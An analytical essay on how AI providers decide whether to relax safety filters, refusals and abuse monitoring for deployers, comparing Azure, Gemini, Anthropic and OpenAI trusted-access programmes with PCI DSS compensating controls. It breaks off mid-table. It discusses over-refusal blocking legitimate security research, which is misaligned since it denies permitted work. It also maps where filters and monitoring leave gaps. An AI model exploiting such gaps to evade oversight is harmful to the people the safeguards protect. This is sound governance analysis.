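# How AI model providers should judge requests from deployers to relax safety settings

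## What does a deployer ask for when it asks to relax a safety setting?

Most companies that build products on large AI models (deployers) use a model operated by another company (the provider). A tutoring app or coding assistant sends its users' text to the provider through an API and gets the model's answer back. The provider trains the model to refuse some requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. Some deployers find that these protections block legitimate work and ask the provider to loosen them, often offering controls of their own in return.

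The *provider* runs the model and sets its default safeguards, which apply unless the provider changes them. The *deployer* is a business customer that uses the model through an API or a cloud platform, either for its own staff or inside a product. The *end user* uses that product and has no direct agreement with the provider. The provider doesn't have to be the company that trained the model. For example, Microsoft is the provider when it hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, because it runs them separately from OpenAI's own services. A *relaxation* is any loosening of a default safeguard for one deployer.

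### The path of one request

When an end user messages a shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on Azure, the shop's software adds its own instructions and sends everything to Microsoft's service. Classifiers (models that label text) check the prompt for violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). If the prompt trips a filter, the service returns an error code instead of an answer. Otherwise, the model may still decline because of its training, which is called a trained refusal. If it does answer, separate filters check the output. For agents, which are models that act by calling other software, Microsoft offers two more checks, one on the call to a tool and one on what the tool sends back.

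A trained refusal and a filter's block can look alike from outside, but they come from separate mechanisms. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about a worm that targets Claude Code and getting a policy-violation notice with a link to an exemption programme. A trained refusal would have been a generic apology. The notice came from a classifier that scans requests before the model can respond, and loosening that classifier would not change the model's training.

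The last layer works across requests and accounts. Microsoft says Azure's abuse monitoring scores how often a customer's traffic contains harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged traffic, and Microsoft employees review the cases it cannot settle. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. This layer can detect what the filters cannot because, according to Microsoft, Azure's harm filters check only the latest user message in an ordinary chat request.

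Other providers layer their safeguards similarly. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its offline classifiers were more powerful than its real-time ones, which makes sense because offline classifiers can take longer to run without making users wait.

### What a severity threshold does

Microsoft grades content in each of the four harm categories as safe, low, medium or high. For violence, low includes fictional scenes that do not glorify it. Medium includes graphic depictions and instructions for hurting a person, and high includes terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks. The threshold is the lowest grade that the filter blocks. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default, for prompts and outputs alike, and lists these options:

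| Azure setting | What the filter blocks | What it lets through | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, medium, high | safe | any customer |
| Medium (default) | medium, high | safe, low | any customer |
| High | high | safe, low, medium | any customer |
| Annotate only | nothing, but the deployer receives the labels | everything | approved customers |
| Off | nothing | everything | approved customers |

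The threshold names are easy to misread. A *low* threshold is the strict setting, so a deployer that moves the violence threshold from medium to high is loosening the filter. Microsoft's own overview of its guardrails gets this backwards, describing low as the least restrictive setting and high as the most restrictive. A deployer's request is less likely to be misread if it states what the filter will let through, e.g. "medium-severity violence in outputs".

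A filter blocks a request when a classifier's score for it is at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score below the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that score at or above it. Because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising it can increase the miss rate and reduce the false alarm rate, or leave either unchanged, but it can't reduce both.

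Suppose a deployer sends 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones. At the medium threshold, the filter stops 90 of the harmful requests and 300 of the legitimate ones, for a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3%. If the high threshold stops 60 harmful requests and 50 legitimate ones, the miss rate rises to 40% and the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%. Switching from medium to high would then let 250 more legitimate requests and 30 more harmful ones reach the model.

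Reducing both kinds of error takes a better classifier or a better model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. So a deployer with too many false alarms may sometimes do better to change models than to ask for a relaxed setting. The trade-off also varies with the traffic. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for these categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may differ in others, so a medium threshold may not give the same protection in Polish as in English.

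In the Gemini API, Google's interface to its Gemini models, the safety threshold applies to the *probability* that content is unsafe, not its severity. According to Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even if a reader finds the second more severe. Loosening the threshold therefore admits content that the classifier is less sure about, some of which may be severe. The cloud version of the API uses both probability and severity by default, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

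### Four kinds of relaxation

*A looser threshold* still filters the worst material, but moving the slider one notch is a bigger change than it looks. By Microsoft's definitions, moving the violence threshold from medium to high lets through instructions for attacking an individual, leaving only the model's trained refusals and the monitoring to guard against them.

*A filter switched off* blocks nothing in its category, though the deployer may still receive safety ratings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends BLOCK_NONE, which returns ratings without blocking, to customers that already run their own moderation. OFF returns no ratings, so a deployer that promises to do its own filtering also has to supply the classifier. Google restricts BLOCK_NONE on its cloud platform to some users, even though OFF is the default there for recent models.

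When a deployer asks for a model that refuses less, the provider either serves a differently trained model or exempts the account from certain classifiers, because no single setting controls refusals. The customer may not be able to tell which the provider has done. Anthropic lets verified security professionals work with fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards, and has divided that access into three tiers since October 2026. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra was limited at its September launch to defensive security tasks such as code review, with more advanced work to follow for trusted users.

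*Reduced monitoring or data retention* is easy to overlook as a relaxation because it doesn't change the model's answers. When Microsoft approves modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing prompts and outputs for human review. Automated review may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. As of September 2025, Google also let cloud customers request an exception from abuse logging.

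Granting one relaxation can make another riskier. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for adjusted cyber safeguards, excluded organisations with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing. Granting both would have left Anthropic with a weaker block and no record of the prompts and outputs it failed to stop.

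A deployer can also loosen a safeguard without meaning to. On Azure, the guardrail that a deployer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the deployer sets violence checks only on the user's input and the final output, nothing the agent sends to its tools or receives from them is scanned for violence.

### Which settings can move, and who can move them

Deployers can make some changes without asking permission. Any Azure customer can choose a low, medium or high filtering threshold. In the Gemini API, Google lets customers adjust five filters: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off unless the customer turns them on. Google attributes this default to the safety of the models themselves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer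 responsible for choosing suitable settings, but applications with less restrictive settings "may be subject to Google's review and approval". On paid accounts, Google also logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations of its use policy.

So filters are off by default on Gemini, while turning them off on Azure requires special permission. Gemini isn't necessarily less protected, since Google may get from training and logging the protection that Azure gets from filters. The risk of changing a setting depends on which safety layers remain, which is hard to tell from the setting's name.

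Other changes need the provider's approval. On Azure, these include switching the harm filters off, setting them to annotate only, and modifying abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers these requests only from customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. Anthropic also requires an application for its adjusted cyber safeguards.

A few safeguards are fixed. Google always blocks content that endangers children, and it says no customer can disable its protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A game studio that loosens the "dangerous content" filter for its villains' dialogue can therefore still run into these protections. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* excluded ransomware development and mass data theft from self-service applications. In September, Anthropic told an applicant in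 a letter, posted by Fintable (2026), that ransomware development stays blocked even for approved customers. Anthropic justifies such bans on the grounds that these capabilities help attackers far more than defenders. Azure seems to have fewer fixed safeguards in its settings. Microsoft calls all its default safety policies configurable, so the limits come from the code of conduct and the model's training.

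### Why deployers ask

A moderation firm that sorts abusive posts for a social network has to feed abuse into the model. The filter may correctly grade a threat as high severity and still block legitimate work. A more accurate classifier would not help this firm, because the purpose of the request isn't clear from the text. Azure customers can configure filters for prompts and outputs separately, so the firm could ask to relax only the input filters, at least if the model returns only a verdict and doesn't quote the post.

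A security team testing its own systems needs the model to find and exploit weaknesses, which is also what an intruder would ask for. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that researchers doing legitimate vulnerability work with Claude had even simple follow-up messages rejected because of something earlier in the conversation, and had to restart the session. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may flag some defensive work. Tim Becker argued that real threat actors use models they host themselves, so the blocks mostly burden defenders. That is a fair point about skilled and well-equipped attackers, but it applies less to people who couldn't set up a capable model of their own, and a block on a hosted model is most likely to stop those people.

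A bank may accept every filter but ask the provider to change its monitoring, because the bank's duties to clients may forbid it to let a vendor keep their data or show it to a reviewer. Microsoft offers modified monitoring for such cases, including for customers who "don't have the right" to permit storage and human review. The bank doesn't want any harmful output, but its request removes evidence that the provider would use to catch a rogue employee or a stolen account.

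### Who gains and who bears the harm

All three requests are reasonable, and the deployer benefits from each. But much of any resulting harm can fall on others: the end user who gets instructions for self-harm, the target of a harassment campaign, or the company whose network someone breaks into with a borrowed login.

In the threshold example's invented figures, relaxing the filter gained 250 legitimate answers and let through 30 more harmful requests. Let each answer be worth *b* to the deployer, let each harmful request cause damage *h* on average, and let the deployer bear a share *a* of that damage. The deployer gains from the relaxation when 250*b* > 30*ah*, but the relaxation does more good than harm overall only when 250*b* > 30*h*. If the deployer bears a tenth of the damage, it can be perfectly honest and still want the looser setting when *h* is between about 8 and 83 times *b*,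 even though the relaxation does more harm than good in that range. The provider's incentives are also mixed, since it earns money from the traffic it lets through.

Deployers try to make up for the relaxed setting by offering something in place of the default, such as their own filter, vetted staff or their own logs. Anything offered this way is a *substitute control*. A substitute becomes a *compensating control*, a term from payment-card and information security, only when someone has shown that it meets the purpose of the original safeguard and offsets the same risk.

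## What do providers require before they agree?

Before relaxing a default safeguard, a provider can ask the deployer who it is, why it needs the change, how it protects its logins, and what will catch the harmful requests that the safeguard would have caught. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI ask a good deal about identity, purpose and logins, but much less about what replaces the safeguard.

Most of the detailed conditions come from *trusted access* programmes, which give vetted customers a less restricted model. The main programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, where knowledge that helps defenders or vaccine makers can also help attackers or weapon makers. Azure's rule is more general and much shorter.

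### Azure starts with customer status

Deployers need Microsoft's approval to turn Azure's guardrails partly or fully off or to modify its abuse monitoring. Only customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply, and each type of request has its own form. Microsoft also mentions "additional requirements" without listing them, and warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring.

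An account team knows who the customer is and has someone to call when there's trouble, but that is no evidence that the customer runs its own filter. A provider can also reject a customer that has no account team before anyone considers the customer's filter. For example, Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported that Microsoft turned down a start-up's request with the stated reason "Unmanaged".

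### Anthropic's three tiers

A company doesn't need special permission to have Claude review its code or patch known flaws. It may need permission for work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's consent, to find the weak points) or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). For this work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since 6 October 2026:

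| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, exploit development | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | organisations | 25 | none |

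Every administrator of an API account counts towards Anthropic's user limits. If an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed access until it is back under the limit. For the two capped tiers, the organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic doesn't say that it tests an applicant's own safeguards, and the two-day target probably leaves too little time to do so.

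For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.
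- A company's in-house team needs proof that the company has a security programme, for example a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid scheme for rewarding outside bug-finders that has run for at least 12 months. It also has to name its leader, show its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- A government team needs the same as an in-house team, minus the proof of a security programme.

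An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised to test critical systems, and must list the activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Of all Anthropic's conditions, the list of blocked activities comes closest to testing whether the applicant needs the relaxation.

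Anthropic wants proof it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a full, dated document. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security controls, it accepts an attestation, the customer's formal statement that a control is in place, rather than evidence that it works. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be phishing-resistant, so a fake login page can't capture and reuse it, and Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys. Red Team applicants already attest to phishing-resistant login, company-domain accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, where staff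 log in through one central company account, and managed devices with malware protection.

Anthropic can verify some of these requirements through account settings, though settings can't confirm that an employer ran background checks. In the Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. The other tiers work in the Console only if API keys are turned off.

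Some activities are prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything requested with stated malicious intent. Approval does not change Anthropic's biology safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, listed reasons to refuse even a genuine organisation. For example, a government might compel the organisation to hand over its access, or it might mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who could put the capabilities to other uses.

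### OpenAI's Daybreak: Blue, Red and a switch

Daybreak is OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, and since August 2026 its trusted access programme has had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommended that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which covers work like reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it.

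OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), written before the tiers had their present names, illustrates what a relaxed tier changes, using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 with default safeguards declined and offered a version scanner instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but wouldn't run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built a tool for attacking live sites and tried it on a local test copy. The user's request didn't mention permission to attack the site, so OpenAI had to rely on vetting for assurance that the user had it.

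Approval for Blue doesn't by itself reduce refusals on the newest models. OpenAI gave these combinations at the end of November 2026:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | reduced refusals | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | reduced refusals |
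| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | standard safeguards | reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue team that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol gets the standard refusals back. A deployer who assumes approval covers every model it uses will be surprised. This makes sense if OpenAI wants more assurance before it reduces refusals on a more capable model. The company says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

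Even with the right tier and model, approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. An administrator first enables it for particular users or for a particular API project. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a setting that is off by default. Software that calls the API selects the tier in the request. These steps keep an approved company's ordinary work under standard safeguards and lower the chance that a customer-facing product gets the relaxed model by accident. They do little against an approved user who means harm, because that user can turn Daybreak on.

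According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first completes a business verification run by the company Persona. OpenAI then checks the organisation's eligibility and suitability, and may ask about its security capabilities and planned work. Red requires enforced single sign-on, and by default, API access to GPT-6 Cyber works only from approved network addresses. OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement can't guarantee access, but on Azure, a customer's relationship with Microsoft determines whether it can apply.

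To meet the login requirement, individuals need a physical security key whose model OpenAI can verify during registration. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get one. If an account no longer has a qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the user must then verify their identity again.

OpenAI's published contract addendum for trusted cyber access also requires the customer to warrant that its application is true, give access only to its own personnel with a valid need, and accept responsibility for everything done with the approved credentials. The customer must report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

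### The biology addendum

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both an application form and a contract. It covers OpenAI's mainline models, while the specialised GPT-Rosalind models have a separate application. Applicants must provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they are authorised to apply for their organisation, and state a research purpose that fits its mission.

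The addendum limits the customer to legitimate, institutionally authorised research described in its approved application. OpenAI's examples include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work, supervised teaching and due diligence on life-science companies. Almost any biology organisation does something on that list, so in practice the limit is what the applicant wrote about its plans. The customer must tell OpenAI when its application answers change materially, and a false or outdated answer is a material breach of contract.

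The customer also ticks boxes to declare that it has:

- misconduct policies and ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel;
- baseline controls against insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for proactively monitoring access to the programme.

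The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise, or any violation of the terms.

Having a named person monitor access is a useful addition to login security, because a hardware key can't stop misuse by a scientist who is entitled to hold it. Naming someone also makes the institution less likely to let monitoring lapse because everyone assumed it was someone else's job. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether "monitoring access" includes reading what the scientists ask the model. If it only means checking the list of approved users, a researcher on that list could misuse the model for months without triggering the 24-hour notice, because nobody would know about the misuse.

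OpenAI says these checks help it distinguish credible, well-governed users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". Such a judgement about applicants can be good without showing that any control would catch a harmful request.

### What each condition establishes

Sorted by what they establish, the conditions look like this:

| What the provider learns | Main conditions | How the provider knows |
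|---|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | managed status on Azure; photo ID; business registration; accreditations and certified staff | mostly documents and records it can check |
| Why it asks | description of the work; approved uses; activities blocked in a lower tier | the applicant's account, judged by a reviewer |
| How it protects its credentials | phishing-resistant login; short-lived keys or none; single sign-on; user limits; approved network addresses | partly attestation, partly settings the provider enforces |
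| What does the job of the relaxed filter | advance approval of each security test; limits on outbound traffic; insider monitoring; human review of output | mostly the applicant's word |

A few conditions fit in more than one row. Background checks, for example, help establish who will use the model and also lower the risk from insiders. A SOC 2 Type II report, which Anthropic accepts as proof of a security programme, contains an auditor's tests of whether controls worked over a period. These tests are much better evidence than an attestation, but they usually cover the company's general security and may not cover what its staff might do with a less restricted model.

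Two other kinds of condition fit none of the rows because the deployer isn't offering them as substitutes, though both reduce the risk. Anthropic limits the relaxation by barring some activities in every tier. It also requires data retention by default, which lets it keep up its own monitoring.

### Does anything do the filter's job?

The safeguards in the last row offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose a penetration tester at an approved firm, with a valid login and a hardware key, asks for an exploit to use against a company that hasn't agreed to a test. The default classifier might have blocked the request. After the relaxation, the other checks wouldn't stop it, because the tester has passed the identity check, the stated purpose is on file, and the login is genuine.

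Advance approval of each test is the most relevant condition because it addresses the one fact that makes this request harmful. It would stop an honest tester who had misunderstood the scope of a job. But Anthropic doesn't describe any step for checking a request against the approval, so a dishonest tester could skip the approval. Anthropic also lists this condition only for in-house and government teams. A firm that tests other companies' systems can instead qualify with a credential such as an accreditation.

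Limits on outbound traffic could stop a tester's own machine from attacking a target whose address is blocked, but they couldn't stop the tester from copying the exploit to another computer. They also help keep stolen data from leaving the company, which may be why they appear among the security controls.

Human review can replace the filter if the reviewer sees the output before anyone uses it. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to name a reviewer before their first project and to keep humans involved in high-impact findings and fixes. This helps catch the model's mistakes. It can also help prevent misuse, but not when testers review their own exploits.

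Anthropic comes closer to a real substitute when a deployer puts a product or service between the model and the end user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch. An end user who can't write prompts can't easily ask for an exploit. Anthropic accepts applications for some products and services built this way, under a separate approval for work that reaches customers. The restriction doesn't apply to the deployer's own staff, and a patch can reveal how to attack systems that haven't installed it. Still, this control would block some harmful requests whoever made them.

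OpenAI comes closer to checking a deployer's controls in its Daybreak partner programme, which is for companies that build or deliver security products. Its engineers help partners "build and validate" a product, "including safeguards and controls". OpenAI doesn't explain what a control must achieve to count as validated.

Some conditions partly replace the default filter, but no published condition requires a deployer to report its own filter's miss rate, provide results on a set of harmful requests, or compare its filter with the default. Google explicitly mentions a replacement filter when it advises deployers to use BLOCK_NONE if they already run their own moderation, but this is only a recommendation. Microsoft's unlisted requirements might include a test of the replacement filter.

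A safeguard that replaces a relaxed filter doesn't have to inspect the same text. A penetration tester who needs exploits can't offer another filter that blocks them, but if an agent carries out the attack itself, the deployer could enforce a list of systems whose owners have consented, and the provider could check whether the agent can reach anything else. In May 2026, OpenAI made wider access depend on greater certainty about the user's identity, the target and the permission for the work, but its published conditions require far more thorough checks of the user's identity than of the target.

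A provider may rely heavily on trust when it relaxes a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, with trusted access and a responsible deployment structure as "the primary safeguard". Unlike OpenAI's broadly available flagship models, GPT-Rosalind has no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers in real time. It is also more capable than GPT-5.5 on some relevant tasks, scoring 53% against 44% on questions about fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures. OpenAI rates it as High capability in biology and chemistry, a category that calls for safeguards against severe harm.

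OpenAI still trains GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weapons, and uses classifiers, account-level signals and, where available, specialist review to look for misuse. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that this plan sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But the classifiers don't block answers as the model produces them, so if the model fails to recognise a malicious request, the user may have the answer before OpenAI detects the misuse. In *Request access*, OpenAI also asks applicants for misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls, an accountable person and tight limits on who gets in, but these measures wouldn't necessarily detect a dangerous answer either.

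OpenAI's other biology arrangements leave more safeguards in place. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weaponisation.

### Why providers rely on identity and trust

The best argument for vetting is that it supplies information missing from the text of a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that might come from a developer trying to fix a program or an intruder planning to break into it. Knowing that it comes from a bank's security team makes the innocent explanation much more likely, though not certain.

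Vetting can therefore give a much better trade-off than relaxing a filter for everyone. Suppose the 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones in the earlier example come from all of a provider's customers together. Relaxing the filter for everyone raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%, which lets through 30 more harmful requests, along with 250 more legitimate ones. If the provider instead relaxes the filter only for vetted customers, and they send half of the legitimate requests but just two of the harmful ones, 125 more legitimate requests get through and, on average, 0.6 more harmful ones. That is about 8 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one in the first case and about 200 in the second.

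These figures are invented, and the most important is the number of harmful requests, which is set at two. None of the three companies estimates that number in its programme conditions. An estimate would have to include requests from rogue employees and stolen accounts, because a provider that vets an organisation still doesn't know everything about the people who will use its login.

Vetting also doesn't lower the miss rate, so a harmful request from an approved account is still four times as likely to get through as before. Fewer harmful requests from those accounts could offset this. Phishing-resistant logins make accounts harder to steal, and people may behave better when their employer has given their team's name to the provider and can lose its access. In this example, such effects would have to prevent three in four harmful requests to cancel out the higher miss rate. That may be possible,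 especially if most misuse comes from stolen accounts, but it needs evidence.

Providers also argue that the relaxation is worth some added risk. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes OpenAI's expansion of its cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, citing a principle of democratised access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to get ahead that may not last. The company therefore aims its safeguards at large-scale malicious use. If that assessment is right, refusing defenders leaves software unpatched, and a provider that demanded a perfect substitute for the relaxed safeguards might do more harm than one that didn't.

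This is a good reason to accept some added risk, but it doesn't show that anything has offset the risk. Accepting the risk calls for evidence that defenders benefit, while showing that it has been offset calls for evidence of how well a control performs. OpenAI makes a claim between these two in its application form for trusted cyber access. It concedes that the checks won't prevent all misuse, but says that together with existing safeguards they significantly reduce the risk of harm.

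Those existing safeguards can limit the harm when identity checks fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Anyone the fault had wrongly let in would still have faced the blocks that Blue leaves in place, including standard safeguards on the newest models. If a similar fault occurred in the GPT-Rosalind programme, only the model's trained refusals could stop a harmful answer before the user received it.

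## What does the compensating-control doctrine demand?

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI ask little about what will replace a relaxed safeguard, which is the main question in payment-card security. Since the first version of that industry's standard, a company that can't meet a rule has been able to offer a different control if it can show that the control does the same job.

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, has 12 principal requirements for protecting card data, covering matters such as encryption, logins and logging. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body founded by the major card brands, intends it for any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security. This includes shops, payment processors, banks and many of their suppliers. The card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle merchants'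 card payments) decide who must comply, not the Council. Their rules determine whether a company fills in a self-assessment questionnaire or has an assessor examine its systems. The assessor is often a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), whom the Council trains and approves.

### The tests in Appendix B

Appendix B of the standard lists what a compensating control must achieve. Before anyone considers the substitute, the company has to document a legitimate technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. A typical constraint is an old system that nobody can update. O'Connor and Bloomfield's *All About INFI*, a Council presentation on exceptions and lapses, rules out poor planning and "business convenience to please the customers" as constraints.

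Cost is a harder case. SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* (2021), written by an assessor, contrasts two companies. One fell behind and forgot to rescan its systems after fixing some flaws, which the assessor regards as plain non-compliance. The other would need $2 million that it hasn't budgeted, which the assessor accepts as a constraint. But a budget is partly a choice, so a company could create its own constraint by underfunding security. Even so, writing the constraint down is useful because the next reviewer can check whether it still applies. For example, an exception granted because of an old system is no longer justified once that system is gone.

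The substitute must also meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement. The intent is the *control objective*, the harm a safeguard exists to prevent, stated without reference to how the safeguard prevents it. O'Connor and Bloomfield illustrate this with an invented rule that staff must cycle to work five days a week to limit air pollution. An employee who comes by quad bike breaks the rule. A company that provides a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control, even though a quad bike is more like a bicycle than a bus is. The Council doesn't define rigour, but presumably the substitute has to apply as strictly as the original, so a check on most logins can't replace a rule that covers every login.

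A control can have the right purpose and still be too weak, so Appendix B also requires "a similar level of defense", meaning that the substitute must sufficiently offset the risk the original was designed to defend against. The Council gives no figure for "similar". It warns that a control that works in one environment may not work in another, because its effect depends on its configuration and on the controls around it. A company therefore can't rely on another company's assessor having accepted the same product.

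The most distinctive test is that a compensating control must go "above and beyond" the other requirements. Suppose a shop's insurer requires a lock, an alarm and a night guard. If the shop removes the alarm, it can't offer the lock as a replacement, because the insurer was already counting on the lock. Similarly, a company that fails one PCI DSS requirement can't compensate with a control that the standard already requires for the same item. It may use a control that the standard requires only in another area, or combine existing controls with new ones. For example, when a vendor hasn't yet released a fix for a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, the Council suggests combining three measures:

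- dividing the internal network into separate segments;
- letting only the necessary devices connect to the vulnerable system;
- monitoring all traffic sent to it for signs of intrusion.

The company must also address any additional risk from not following the original requirement. This overlaps with the test of similar defence, but here the company must consider what it loses by dropping the original control as well as what the substitute adds. A substitute may depend on something that the original didn't need, such as a firewall rule that a technician could change by mistake.

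Finally, the control must address the requirement now and in the future, so it can't make up for a task the company missed. The standard requires an external vulnerability scan at least once every three months, and a company that skipped the spring scan can't carry it out in autumn. In an FAQ, the PCI Security Standards Council says an assessor may still pass the company, but not on the basis of a compensating control. The company must have resumed the scans under a documented, repeatable process, shown that an exceptional circumstance caused the lapse, fixed the cause, and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. Recurring failures don't count as exceptional.

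This rule has been explicit only since version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022. Lauren Holloway, a director at the PCI Security Standards Council, said the Council had never intended compensating controls to excuse missed tasks. The rule matters because a substitute added afterwards could not have protected anyone while the gap was open. SecureTrust's assessor gives the example of a retailer that stops installing security patches during the holiday season. Its extra logging and intrusion protection must be running when patching stops, and the assessor looks for old log entries to confirm that they were.

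The company also needs a process that keeps the control working after the assessment, and the assessor must evaluate it again every year. Practitioners disagree about how long a compensating control should last. Tripwire, a security company, calls compensating controls temporary fixes that organisations should replace with the original control as soon as possible. SecureTrust's assessor describes a common three-year plan in which a company uses the substitute in the first year, budgets for the proper fix in the second and installs it in the third. But the assessor says a company can keep using a substitute for as long as it needs it and the substitute still works.

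Tripwire notes that compensating controls can apply to nearly every requirement except the ban on keeping sensitive authentication data, such as a card's PIN or security code, after a payment is authorised. The standard forbids most companies to store this data even in encrypted form.

### One worksheet that passes and one that fails

The company sets out its case on the worksheet in Appendix C, completing one for each requirement it can't meet. Many of these cases concern logins. In O'Connor and Bloomfield's chart of examples from a questionnaire for assessor companies, 123 examples concern identifying and authenticating users, compared with 68 for protecting stored card data, 45 for secure software and 29 for security testing.

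In June 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance with completed examples. FAIR Institute's *The Equivalent Zone* describes one about multi-factor authentication, which PCI DSS requires for all access to the systems that hold card data. In it, a company's old payment platform can't work with modern multi-factor logins, and modifying it would end the vendor's support. The company therefore makes staff go through a *jump host*, a separate computer that is the only way into the platform, and requires the second factor there.

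The failing example comes from Appendix B. A company doesn't encrypt administrators' passwords sent over the network, and offers its other password rules as the compensating control. The table shows both cases in the worksheet's six fields. The Council supplied the controls for both cases and the constraint for the first. The other entries are illustrative.

| Worksheet field | Passes: a second factor at the jump host | Fails: password rules in place of encryption |
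|---|---|---|
| Constraint | the platform can't support multi-factor login, and changing it would end vendor support | an old system can't encrypt passwords in transit |
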